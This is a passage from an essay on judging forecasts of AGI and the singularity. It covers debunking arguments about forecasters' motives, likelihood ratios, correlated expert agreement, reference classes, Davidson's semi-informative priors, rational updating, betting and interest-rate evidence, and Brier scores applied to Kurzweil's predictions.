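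One objection to the second premise is that an irrelevant cause may still lead people towards the truth. Vavova discusses this through the case of the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who in 1961 chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate study because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation from Oxford tended to accept the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths, while those from Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. An analytic truth, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", is true because of what its words mean, while a synthetic truth depends on how the world is. It disturbed Cohen that he seemed to hold his view because of where he had studied.

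Vavova thinks that whether Cohen should have worried depends on how the two universities compare. If he had reason to think that Harvard students were more likely to be swayed by a charismatic teacher, he could keep his view. If he thought the two places trained philosophers equally well, he should have become less confident, because one group had gone wrong and it could easily have been his. He can't rely on his own answer to the disputed question when comparing them, so he can't rate Oxford higher for producing graduates who hold the view he thinks correct.

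AI researchers are in a similar position, since those who work on AGI tend to expect human-level AI sooner than other AI researchers do. A researcher in either group might have held the other view if she had joined a different laboratory. To justify trusting her own group's forecasts over the other's, she needs something besides the arguments her group already accepts, such as evidence that it has better predicted what AI systems would be able to do.

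One objection to the third premise is that a motive sometimes leads to good reasons. Kahane allows that Marx's disease might have given him the idea and also driven him to look for evidence, which might then have sustained his belief and justified it after the fact. But if the disease also made him accept bad arguments, he was only rationalising. The two cases are hard for an observer to tell apart, and often for the believer too.

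Vavova's thought experiment about pet therapy shows why a believer can't settle the matter by looking again at her own reasons. A participant reads data on whether pets help chronically ill elderly patients and leaves the laboratory convinced that they do. The experimenters then write to say that they flashed hidden cues at half of the participants to make them read the data that way, and that they can't disclose who was in which half. She can't reasonably reply, "Pet therapy works, and I believe it works, so luckily I was in the other half," because that relies on the belief the letter gave her reason to doubt.

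But if people needed independent grounds for trusting all of their reasoning, nobody could believe anything. White is suspicious of such demands for this reason. No one can prove from a neutral starting point, for example, that she isn't a brain in a vat. Vavova proposes a weaker requirement, that people should lose confidence only to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. The participant in the experiment has such a reason, because she has learned of a 50% chance that someone tampered with her judgement. A critic who merely says that a forecaster might be fooling herself has not given her such a reason, because the mere possibility of error isn't enough.

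Many real cases fall between these two. In *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, Yarandi calls them grey cases, in which learning about the origin of a belief worries the believer but doesn't justify giving the belief up. He thinks the worry still gives the believer a practical reason to address it. For example, a forecaster who realises that she badly wants AGI by 2035 might ask a colleague who doesn't care when AGI arrives to review her estimate.

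Vavova argues that the origin of a belief can matter even when the same evidence allows more than one reasonable conclusion, because the believer may still have broken her own rules. Suppose 2035 and 2060 are both reasonable dates for AGI, and a person's upbringing decided between them. Even if that influence is harmless, someone who values consistency but moves her date earlier after good news and never later after bad has reasoned badly by her own standards, however defensible the date.

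Kahane stresses that a debunking argument can show that someone isn't justified in believing a claim, but not that the claim is false. Such arguments can also apply to both sides of a dispute at once.

### What a motive does to a probability

The likelihood ratio makes it easier to see how much a forecaster's motive matters. It measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Here the evidence is the forecaster's statement that AGI will arrive soon.

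Suppose that before hearing from her, you give the claim a 10% chance of being true. You also think there is a 90% chance she would say "soon" if it were true and a 30% chance if it were false. In 1,000 such cases, the claim would be true in 100, and she would say "soon" in 90 of them. It would be false in 900, and she would say "soon" in 270 of those. She would therefore be right in 90 of the 360 cases in which she says "soon", or 25%.

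A quicker method is to multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. Her likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.3, or 3, so the odds become 3 to 9, which is again 25%. The table gives the results for this forecaster and three others, all starting from 10%. All the figures are invented.

| Forecaster | Says "soon" if true | Says "soon" if false | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
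|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly reliable | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 25% |
| Partly swayed by a motive | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 14% |
| Would say it either way | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 10% |
| Speaks against her interest | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | 53% |

A successful debunking argument shows that a forecaster is like the third one, whose statement is worthless as evidence. A reader who had trusted her and raised his probability from 10% to 25% should return to 10%, and no lower. This can feel like learning that the claim is false, but he has only lost a reason for believing it. Her statement would count against the claim only if she were more likely to make it when the claim was false. That could happen if companies with little to show talked about AGI to keep their investors while companies close to building it kept quiet, but a critic would need evidence of this pattern as well as of the motive.

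The second row is probably the most common case. A motive usually makes a person more likely to say something false without making her indifferent to the truth, so her testimony is still evidence, though weaker. It can also be very informative when she doesn't say what suits her. If the second forecaster declines to say "soon", the probability falls from 10% to less than 3%, because she would have said it nine times out of ten if it were true.

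The forecaster in the last row is reluctant to say "soon" even when it is true, but she hardly ever says it when it is false, so her saying it is stronger evidence than the same word from the other three. She might be a well-known sceptic who would lose face by changing her mind. The figure of 0.05 assumes that she has good judgement as well as honesty, though. A sincere person who is easily convinced might say "soon" with probability 0.5 whether or not it is true, and her willingness to lose face by saying it would then not be evidence about AI. Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is limited as evidence in the same way.

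A published argument needs separate treatment because readers can assess it without trusting its author. Suppose a chart of computing costs doubles the odds that a claim is true, from 1:9 to 2:9, or about 18%. Learning that the chart's author had a motive doesn't change those odds. If her confidence rests only on the chart, readers who have already counted the chart should not count her confidence as further evidence.

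Motives still matter for the parts of an argument that readers can't see. Kurzweil chose the 49 machines on his computing curve, and someone who wanted a smooth exponential could have left out machines that didn't fit. That possibility is a good reason to compile a second list. If the second list gives the same curve, Kurzweil's motives no longer matter.

### Why ten forecasters can count for fewer than ten

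If one fairly reliable forecaster moves the probability from 10% to 25%, ten whose errors are unrelated should move it much further. Each one triples the odds, so ten turn odds of 1 to 9 into odds of 6,561 to 1, a probability of 99.98%. Errors are unrelated when one forecaster being wrong makes it no more likely that the next is wrong too. If all ten are repeating something they read in the same report, they count as one forecaster, and the probability should be 25%.

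Even a small chance of copying greatly weakens the evidence from agreement. Suppose that, whether or not the claim is true, there is a 10% chance that all ten are repeating a single fairly reliable source and a 90% chance that each judged separately. If the claim is true, the probability that all ten say "soon" is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.404. If it is false, the probability is 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.3¹⁰, or about 0.030. The likelihood ratio is about 13, which gives a 60% probability that the claim is true. Three separate forecasters who agreed would give a ratio of 27, so these ten provide weaker evidence than three independent ones. Ten independent people would almost never make the same mistake, so if the claim is false, copying is by far the most likely explanation for their agreement.

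People who forecast AI often belong to communities that read the same essays, go to the same conferences and compare their estimates. Their errors can be related even if nobody deliberately copies anyone else. If they all rely on the same misleading data, they will be wrong in similar ways.

Communities also choose their members, which can weaken the evidence from their agreement even more than copying does. In an example Kahane takes from the philosopher Tim Mulgan, nearly all philosophers think Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives its users any pleasant experiences they like, refutes the view that only pleasure makes a life go well. Mulgan points out that many undergraduates aren't convinced, and few of those become philosophers. The profession's near-unanimity is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. If an AI organisation hired only people who already expected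 AGI soon, ten of its employees would say "soon" whether or not it was true, and their agreement would leave the probability at 10%. The same problem applies to a group of sceptics who hire one another.

Agreement doesn't protect a belief from debunking, either. Vavova reports that White traces worries about a belief's origins to disagreement. In his view, Cohen should worry because clever people at Harvard disagreed with him, and the fact that he happened to go to Oxford gives him no further reason to. Vavova replies that if a dictator had brainwashed everyone, nobody would disagree, yet they would all have reason to doubt their beliefs once they found out. So a community that expects a singularity can't reassure itself by noting that no member objects. A member who breaks with the community's view deserves more weight than one who repeats it, because she does so despite pressure to agree.

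### The enthusiast, the alarmist and the sceptic

In 2002 the psychologist Emily Pronin and her colleagues reported that people rate themselves as less prone to common biases than the average American. Critics of singularity forecasts are not exempt from this tendency, so the debunking argument needs to meet the same standard whoever it is aimed at.

Critics usually attribute the forecasts of enthusiasts such as Kurzweil to the hope of escaping death. This hope would plausibly lead to such forecasts whether or not they were true, since a man who dreads dying would want machines to save him either way. The evidence that it actually does so is patchy, because experiments on death and belief in progress have mostly been weak and forecasters' predicted dates don't track their ages. The critics' weakest assumption, at least for Kurzweil's claims about computers, is that the forecasts have no independent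 support. He published his data, others can check them, and a person with no interest in living forever could accept the trend they show. That assumption looks much stronger for his claim that future minds will bring back the dead, which has no known mechanism. A critic would do better to target that claim than his whole forecast.

Both premises of the debunking argument have problems when applied to the alarmist. Nobody has tested the five proposed attractions of doom on people who forecast AI, and a critic who can't say which of them influenced an alarmist can't say that it left no room for evidence. Fear could equally have made the same person avoid thinking about the danger. The second premise has a problem because fear tends to grow with danger, so it isn't random. The argument works better against treating the number of alarmists as evidence than against any one alarmist's belief. Many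 alarmists know each other and draw on the same few arguments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached their views independently.

The standard explanation of scepticism is that AI researchers remember the field's embarrassing predictions and want to stay respectable. This may well be true of many of them, so the first premise is at least plausible. But the predictions were embarrassing because they failed. Simon predicted that machines would be able to do all human work within twenty years, and when that period ended in 1985 they were nowhere near it. A researcher who grew cautious after watching this happen was responding to evidence about how hard the problem is, so the second premise is weaker. It becomes stronger if the caution has become a habit and the researcher would now say "not soon" whatever the machines could do.

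Many sceptics also use debunking arguments, and they sometimes expect too much from them. Explaining away the beliefs of every enthusiast and alarmist would only return the probability of a singularity to what it was before we considered their opinions. A sceptic who thinks that probability should be close to zero still has to give a separate reason.

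## Testing a forecast before its date arrives

Nobody can know whether Kurzweil's forecast for 2045 is right until that year, and knowing why he made it doesn't settle the question. But readers can already check whether a forecast is specific, what it assumes, how it compares with similar past cases, how the forecaster has revised it, and whether the forecaster has staked anything on it. These checks apply equally to enthusiasts, alarmists and sceptics.

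### Finding the claim and what it assumes

A forecast is only worth testing if it rules something out. Armstrong and Sotala recommend restating it as a claim about what people will observe. Schmidhuber, for example, predicts an "Omega point" around 2040, and a reader has to work out what would count as one and, more importantly, what wouldn't. Altman's claim that the singularity is already under way has the same problem. If the singularity has no tipping point, it is hard to name anything that could happen next year to count against the claim.

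Even a philosophical argument may contain a checkable claim. In 1961 the philosopher John Lucas argued that no machine could equal a human mind. He relied on Gödel's theorem, which shows that any consistent formal system containing arithmetic has a true sentence it can't prove. Lucas thought people could see that such a sentence was true. His conclusion sets no limit on what a machine might do, so nobody can test it by watching machines. Armstrong and Sotala extract a weaker claim, that self-reference will cause trouble for the designers of advanced AI. People can check this claim, and it is more likely to be true, but Lucas might not accept it as his.

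The method's weakness is that the critic chooses how to restate the forecast. Schopenhauer's satirical guide to winning arguments recommends stretching an opponent's claims and narrowing one's own, and a critic can do either while pretending to clarify. Asking the forecaster whether she accepts the new wording helps, but she may reject it simply because it could prove her wrong.

The next step is to find the assumptions. Lucas assumed that a program running on a real computer is more like a perfect logician, who knows everything that follows from her axioms, than like a person. Anyone who rejects that assumption can accept Gödel's theorem and still expect AGI.

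Forecasters often assume that only hard work remains before AI arrives. They estimate how many operations the brain performs each second, find the year in which an affordable computer will match it, and predict AI for that year. Armstrong and Sotala call this a "grind" argument. People are fairly good at predicting how long hard work will take, at least on projects that aren't their own. They are much worse at predicting when an insight will come, which is why mathematicians seldom say when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859. Nobody knows which insights AI still needs, if any. A forecaster who makes a grind argument therefore has to show that faster computers are enough, and many don't try to.

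A determined critic can keep finding assumptions until a simple forecast turns into a hundred pages of special cases. Armstrong and Sotala suggest stopping when both sides agree that they have identified the assumptions they really disagree about. This usually leaves the forecast weaker than it looked, because it no longer covers futures in which its assumptions fail.

### Changing the history and changing the author

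Forecasts that extend a trend are harder to examine because forecasters often don't explain what causes the trend. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) propose a "counterfactual resiliency check" in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. The critic imagines a small change to history that the model doesn't account for, then asks whether the pattern would still have appeared.

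They test a model by the economist Robin Hanson by asking whether small changes in history would have broken its pattern. The model predicts the next sudden jump in the rate of growth from the timing of earlier ones, which Hanson attributes to brains, hunting, farming and industry. But a different climate could have confined early humans to one region for longer. The ancient Greeks might have begun a slow industrial revolution, or Europe might have had little coal and industrialised late. If these histories are plausible, the dates of the jumps were partly accidental and are a poor guide to the next one. Moore's law does better, because it is hard to think of a small change that would have broken it, provided that technological civilisation survives. If someone objects that it also needed a free market, the test has revealed another assumption behind the forecast.

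Nobody can rerun history, so the result depends on the critic's view of the past. Someone who thinks industry was bound to arise around 1800 will conclude that Hanson's model passes. Armstrong and colleagues accept this, and use the check to show what else a believer in the model has to believe rather than to refute it. A model that passes can still fail in the future. Moore's law could have held through many changes to twentieth-century history and still end when components reach the size of atoms.

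Readers can also guard against their own loyalties. Armstrong and Sotala advise judging a non-expert's forecast without knowing who wrote it. If that is impossible, they suggest imagining that it came from the Archbishop of Canterbury, the investor Warren Buffett or the Unabomber, an anti-technology terrorist, and seeing whether it becomes more or less convincing. It shouldn't, because a non-expert's forecast should be judged on the reasons given for it.

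The advice needs changing for experts, whose judgement may be worth something beyond the arguments they write down. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's ten-step estimate contains both explicit reasoning and expert judgement. Readers should judge the multiplication the same way if they imagine that a lifelong critic of AI did it. The 16% for running costs is partly a judgement, so it is reasonable to care that Sanders works at OpenAI. The check is therefore most useful for separating the parts of a forecast that depend on trust in the forecaster from the parts that don't.

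### The quarrel over which past cases count

Taking the outside view means predicting an outcome from the record of similar cases rather than from the details of the case at hand. In one experiment, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline and finished one day before it. When asked about earlier essays, they said they had usually finished one day before the deadline, so they would have predicted better by relying on that record instead of their plans.

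People disagree about which past cases the singularity resembles. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky calls this dispute "reference class tennis" and describes three rival choices. A LessWrong user called taw compared the expectation with earlier beliefs in the coming of a new world, all of which he said had failed, and concluded that it would too. Hanson compared a singularity with earlier jumps in growth and concluded that another was likely. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose, he would pick the origin of life and the start of human design, after which anyone who had expected things to carry on as before would have looked absurdly cautious.

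Hanson's choice at least produces a number. According to the figures Yudkowsky quotes, animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the population of human hunters doubled every 230,000 years, farmers doubled every 860 years, and the industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. Growth therefore sped up roughly 150-fold, then 270-fold, then 57-fold. If the next speedup falls between the smallest and largest of these, the new economy would double every three to fourteen weeks. Yudkowsky reports Hanson's own figure as one to two weeks.

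This is a lot to infer from three jumps, especially since the thing that doubles changes from brains to people to economic output. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson grants that his theory can't be tested as well as one in physics, but says that economists can often offer useful insights about unprecedented situations. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the series broke, Hanson put the chance of it breaking at between a quarter and a half.

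Yudkowsky accepts that the outside view works for homework, where the next essay resembles hundreds of past ones about as closely as they resemble one another. But he argues that self-improving AI differs from farming far more than one essay differs from another. He also objects to using the outside view to end an argument, as if anyone who went on to discuss how AI works were showing off. Hanson replied that he had discussed those details with Yudkowsky for years. He thinks that using the outside view and reasoning about how AI works differ only in degree. For him, the useful question is whether a forecaster's concepts have proved reliable elsewhere, and he doubts that "intelligence" and "self-improving" have.

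Yudkowsky's alternative is to reason about causes and accept a vaguer answer. His 2008 post *The Weak Inside View* applies this to Moore's law. Human engineers produced the trend, so progress ought to speed up if minds running a million times faster took over the engineering, though he declines to say by how much. One commenter answered that computers already help to design chips, and that each generation of chips needs more of this help just to keep the same pace. Another complained that a prediction without a date can never fail. Yudkowsky replied that he couldn't make up numbers he didn't have. That is honest, but it leaves a reader with little to check before superhuman engineers exist.

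Yudkowsky seems right that no list of past cases settles the question, and Hanson is right that untested concepts deserve suspicion. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of their side predictions, gives Hanson a slight edge. The best use of the outside view here may be to try several sets of past cases and see how much the forecasts differ. *Model Combination and Adjustment* describes the alternative, in which each side picks its own reference class and stops engaging with the other. People also use the term "outside view" loosely. In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, lists the things people have called by that name, including some that involve no counting of cases, such as a hunch that an event is rare or a feeling that AI risk sounds like science fiction.

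### A baseline from seventy years without AGI

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, avoids choosing a single set of cases. He asks what someone should believe if they had been in isolation since 1956, when AI research began, and had learned each year only how much effort had gone into the field and that AGI had not yet arrived. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, at no greater cost.

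Davidson starts from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. The rule treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and initially assumes every value of that chance is equally likely. Applied to AGI, this implies that researchers in 1956 had a 50% chance of succeeding in their first year and a 91% chance within ten, which is absurd. He keeps the method but lets the forecaster choose a lower chance for the first year.

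If p is the chance of success in the first year and n years have failed, the chance of success within the next m years is

m / (1/p + n − 1 + m).

Davidson's central value for p is 1/300. After 70 years without AGI, the chance of it arriving within the next ten years is then 10/(300 + 70 − 1 + 10), or 2.6%. If p is 1/50, the highest value he thinks anyone could easily defend, the chance is 7.8%.

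The choice of p matters most, and Davidson derives it from several sets of past cases. One contains 11 ambitious technologies that scientists set out to develop, which took a median of 75 years. The median wait in his model is 1/p − 1 years, so those cases alone would suggest a p of 1/76 and a 6.5% chance over the next ten years. He considers all such arguments weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his figures by a factor of three or more.

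His other choices also affect the answer. In 2021, the version that counted each year as a trial gave a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. The chance rose to 8% when he defined a trial as a fixed percentage increase in total research effort, and to 15% when he used computing power instead. Both were growing fast, so a few years contained many trials. His overall estimate was 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%.

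Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a visual guide to the model, stresses that the result depends heavily on the subjective choice of past cases. A commenter on its LessWrong version calls the model useless because a "first trial" at AGI has no clear meaning. Davidson replies to this sort of objection that the trials needn't be real. He also tried models in which researchers have to complete several steps in order. These gave much lower chances of AGI in the early years, but after a few decades the chances were within a factor of two of those from his main model.

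A more serious limitation is that the model takes no account of how capable current systems are or how fast they are improving. At the end of 2020, with p at 1/300, it gave a chance of 1 in 364 for the following year. After 70 failed years it gives 1 in 370. The estimate fell slightly even though AI systems had meanwhile learned to complete programming tasks that take people many hours. The omission can also make the estimates too high. Davidson thought in 2021 that the model's chances for the next few years were too high because the systems of the time were so far from AGI.

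Still, the formula shows what a forecaster must be relying on. In the yearly version, starting in 1956, the chance of AGI in the next ten years can't exceed 12.5%, however optimistic the first-year estimate was. Anyone who gives 50% is therefore relying on evidence about recent progress, or on a different way of counting trials, and should say which. A sceptic who gives less than 1% must also explain her estimate. If seventy years of failure are her only evidence, her first-year estimate p must be below about 1/920, which means that in 1956 she would have expected AGI to take more than nine centuries.

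### How a probability should move

Revisions are evidence of a forecaster's rationality because a rational person doesn't expect her estimate to rise or fall on average. If she now says 30% but is sure that next year's results will raise her estimate to 40%, she already has a reason to say 40%. She can expect to change her mind, as long as the possible changes average out to zero. For example, if she sees a one-in-three chance that the results will raise her estimate to 50% and a two-in-three chance that they will lower it to 20%, the weighted average of her possible future estimates is 30%, the same as her current estimate.

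The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin built a test on this idea in "Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating" (2021). They measure movement by adding up the squared changes in the probability. They measure uncertainty by p(1 − p), where p is now the current probability. Uncertainty is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

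In the example, the squared change is 0.04 for a rise to 50% and 0.01 for a fall to 20%. Weighted by their probabilities, these give an expected movement of 0.02. Uncertainty starts at 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. It will be 0.25 if her estimate rises and 0.16 if it falls, an average of 0.19, so the expected fall in uncertainty is also 0.02.

Suppose a forecaster goes from 50% to 80%, then to 40%, then to 70%. Her movement adds up to 0.34, but her uncertainty has fallen only from 0.25 to 0.21. She has changed her forecast a lot but learned little, as might happen if she overreacts to each new AI model. A person who barely reacts to news shows the opposite pattern, becoming nearly certain with less movement than the fall in uncertainty requires.

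The equality holds only on average, so one erratic sequence of forecasts could be bad luck. The test needs many questions, with forecasts given as probabilities rather than dates. No one can apply it to a single forecast of AGI, but it would work on a forecaster who gave monthly probabilities for a hundred smaller events, such as a system passing a certain examination by December.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied the principle to fear in his essay "Predictable updating about AI risk" (2023). He noticed that new AI systems made the danger feel more real to him even when they did roughly what he had expected. If a person expects to be more alarmed once machines are visibly smarter, and thinks that alarm will be justified, she should be more alarmed already. The same reasoning limits how much alarm she can expect. If she now gives catastrophe a 5% chance, she can give at most a 10% chance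 to someday reasonably raising that estimate to 50%. Anything higher would imply more than a 5% chance of catastrophe today, because half of those cases would end in one.

Carlsmith's advice helps only with changes of mind that the person would endorse. Someone who expects to panic when her friends do, for example, has no reason to panic early. The advice applies equally to a sceptic who privately expects to concede within a few years that AGI is close.

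### Why AGI can stay twenty years away

A rational forecaster can keep moving her predicted date later without violating this principle, as in the old joke that AI is always twenty years off. Suppose she thinks AGI has a 3.5% chance of arriving in any given year, whatever has happened before. The chance that it has arrived reaches 49% after nineteen years and 51% after twenty, so her median is twenty years away. If a year passes without AGI, she faces the same odds as before, so her median is still twenty years away.

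She can foresee that the date will probably slip, but not that it will slip on average. With a 3.5% chance of AGI each year, her average waiting time is 1/0.035, or about 28.6 years. There is a 96.5% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this year, which would move her average date one year later, and a 3.5% chance that it does, which would move the date about 27.6 years earlier. These changes cancel out when weighted by their probabilities.

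Her probability for any fixed date has to fall, though. If she gave 51% to AGI within twenty years and ten have passed without it, she should now give about 30% to its arriving by the original deadline. A forecaster who announces a new date without becoming less confident in the old one isn't following this model. A forecaster who says each year that the field has moved closer isn't following it either, because with a constant chance each year, the expected wait stays the same.

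Seventy years without AGI should also make her doubt the 3.5%. If that had been the true chance every year since 1956, the chance of reaching 2026 without AGI would have been only about 8%. Davidson's formula accounts for this doubt, so its median date moves back even faster, by two years for each year without AGI.

### What forecasters did in 2025 and 2026

Recent forecasts, by contrast, have mostly moved to earlier dates. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), which language models largely drafted and researchers checked, collects the main revisions. On Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. In surveys of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 in 2022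 to 2047 in 2023.

A real surprise can justify a large change, so a shift of 37 years doesn't prove that the earlier forecasters were irrational. A long run of small moves in the same direction would be more suspicious, since anyone could have beaten the median by assuming that it would keep moving. The Metaculus median could also have moved without any user revising an estimate, if people who expect AGI soon joined after 2022.

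Since the end of 2024 the median has hardly followed a trend. Benjamin Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours recorded it as 2031 at that time. It had moved to about 2033 by early 2026, and by July, according to Metaculus's own list of questions, it was October 2032. The remaining wait was about six and a half years at the end of 2024 and a little over six in July 2026. This is the twenty-year pattern on a shorter scale, and a constant chance of roughly 10% a year would produce it. But at 10% a year there would be only about a 12% chance of another twenty years without AGI, so if the pattern lasted that long, it would be evidence against the forecast.

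The wording of a question can change a forecast more than several years of news. When the 2023 survey asked about the full automation of labour, the median answer was 2116, 69 years later than for machines that outperform people at every task. Part of the gap is reasonable, because employers may be slow to adopt machines that could do the work. But employers seem unlikely to pass up better and cheaper workers for 69 years, so many respondents had probably not thought the two answers through together. Sarma and colleagues also point out that Metaculus has to define AGI narrowly enough to judge whether it has arrived, which probably makes its dates earlier than those of surveys.

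The AI Futures Project, a small research group that Kokotajlo leads, has revised its forecasts in both directions. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI automates its own development in 2027 and soon surpasses everyone. The group considered 2027 especially likely, but Kokotajlo's own median at the time was 2028. In November he said "around 2030", and in December the group released a new model that predicted programming would be automated several years later than the old model had. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead then moved their dates earlier in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026). They estimated that the length of programming tasks AI can complete was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months.

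Moving a forecast later and then earlier is what one would expect of people who follow the evidence, though critics treated the delay as an admission of failure. The size of the revisions is more of a problem. When a date four or five years away shifts by a year or more within months, readers learn little from the median without the range around it. The December change also came mainly from new assumptions about how much partly automated research speeds up progress, rather than from events, which suggests that the first model left out some of the group's uncertainty.

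Forecasters could make such revisions easier to judge by saying in advance what would cause them. Sarma and colleagues suggest, for example, that people who expect a long wait for AGI should reconsider if AI systems complete several-week software projects on their own, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. A person who expects AGI by 2030 should likewise name a result that would make them expect it later, such as two years without growth in the length of tasks AI can complete.

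### Bets, savings and interest rates

A forecaster who bets on her date has a reason to state what she really thinks. In a 2017 bet, the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan paid first because Yudkowsky could not collect if the world had ended.

The bet is weaker evidence of Yudkowsky's beliefs than it seems. It is a thirteen-year loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, which he repays only if the world survives. But an ordinary loan would also go unpaid if the world ended. If he could have borrowed elsewhere at 2%, he would have owed about $129 in 2030 instead of $200, so the bet was a worse deal than borrowing, however likely he thought doom was. If 5.5% was the best rate he could get, the bet was no better or worse than a loan, whatever he believed. The stakes were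 also small, and he said he was partly hoping to exploit Caplan's habit of winning his bets.

Public betting markets involve more people but have similar problems. Sarma and colleagues note that a bet on a distant date ties up money for years, and that someone with a large investment in AI could profit from moving the price in a market with few traders.

Personal savings are a bigger stake than most bets. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told *The Atlantic* in 2025 that he doesn't save for retirement because he doesn't expect the world to be around. This is good evidence of sincerity, as are the costly resignations at AI companies. But it is hard to infer much from a forecaster who does save, because the right amount to save depends on what they expect AGI to do. A person who expects AGI to make everyone rich has little reason to save, while one who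 expects it to destroy their wages should save as much as they can and buy shares. Even someone who gives extinction a 50% chance needs a pension in case it doesn't happen.

The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish looked for the same evidence in the behaviour of everyone who saves or borrows. In "AGI and the EMH" (2023), they argue that expecting either a paradise or a catastrophe should raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People who expect to be far richer in ten years want to spend some of that wealth now, so they save less and borrow more. People who expect to be dead in ten years see little point in saving. In both cases, borrowers have to offer lenders higher rates.

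A standard formula in economics expresses the argument as

r = ρ + δ + θg.

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly chance that everyone dies, g is the expected growth of consumption, and θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. Suppose impatience is 1%, θ is 1 and expected growth is 1.5%. With no risk of extinction, the real rate is 2.5%. If everyone expected 30% annual growth instead, the rate would be 31%. If they expected 1.5% growth but a 3.5% chance of extinction each year, it would be 6%.

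When Chow and his colleagues published, the American government could borrow for thirty years at a real rate below 2%. They concluded that investors did not expect either outcome within that time, and that anyone who did could profit by betting on higher rates. That profit could come before the singularity, since rates would rise as soon as enough other people changed their minds. Long-term real rates did rise over the following two years, but they stayed far below anything the formula implies for a singularity, and heavy government borrowing can also raise them.

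Expecting either a boom or a catastrophe would push interest rates up, so a reader can use them to test both forecasts. Share prices are less useful because a coming boom would raise them and a coming catastrophe would lower them. The interest rate test assumes that investors have thought about the question. A pension fund that buys thirty-year bonds to match its obligations may never have considered a singularity, and the few investors who expect one may not have enough money to move such a large market. People who fear losing their jobs to machines might also save more, which would lower rates and hide the effect.

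Low interest rates also don't count against every forecast of AGI. Chow and his colleagues were looking for signs that investors expected growth of around 30% a year or extinction. A person who expects machines to match people at most intellectual tasks in 2032, and the economy to absorb them gradually, can accept what the bond market implies. Someone who expects a singularity that year has to explain why so many people are still willing to lend at 2 or 3% until the 2050s.

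## Scoring forecasts against what happened

Many people who expect a singularity, or dismiss one, have also made smaller predictions whose dates have passed. Their records are hard to use as a measure of how well they forecast, because most gave no probabilities and some graded their own predictions.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and the same holds for every other probability she uses. Clearer Thinking, a website that teaches reasoning skills, expresses this as the rule that confidence and accuracy should rise and fall together.

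The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the best-known score for probability forecasts in 1950. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, so a lower score is better. An event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose a visionary gives each of ten events a 90% chance, and six of them happen. The squared gap between her forecast and the outcome is 0.01 for each of the six and 0.81 for each of the other four. Her score is the average, 0.33, and lower is better. A colleague who gave each event 60% would have squared gaps of 0.16 and 0.36, and score 0.24. Someone with no opinion who answered 50% every time would score 0.25, which beats the visionary even though most of what she predicted came true.

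The same calculation shows why exaggerating worsens a forecaster's expected score. If she had believed 60% but announced 90% to sound bold, her expected score would have been 0.33 instead of 0.24.

Good forecasting takes more than calibration. The colleague was perfectly calibrated but gave no hint about which six events would happen. A third forecaster who gave 90% to those six and 10% to the rest would have scored 0.01.

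Scores also depend on the questions. In a desert where it rains one day in a hundred, a person who says "1%" every morning will score about 0.01 without knowing any meteorology. A sceptic who gives 1% to every dramatic technological change will do nearly as well in most years. We can therefore compare people's scores fairly only if they answered the same questions.

### Kurzweil's grades, from 86% to 7%

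Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. He didn't attach probabilities to his predictions, so graders have counted how many came true.

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) divided what he had written about 2009 into 147 predictions. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up the 86% that his admirers quote. He told Fortune (2017) that anyone who searched online would find a 150-page paper with this result, but did not mention in that answer that he had written it. When asked for a prediction that failed, he named self-driving cars by 2009.

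In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, who had tested the Maes-Garreau law with Sotala, split Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group, from the volunteering site Youtopia, rated them separately. Armstrong later repeated the exercise for the 2019 predictions with 34 volunteers, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the percentages.

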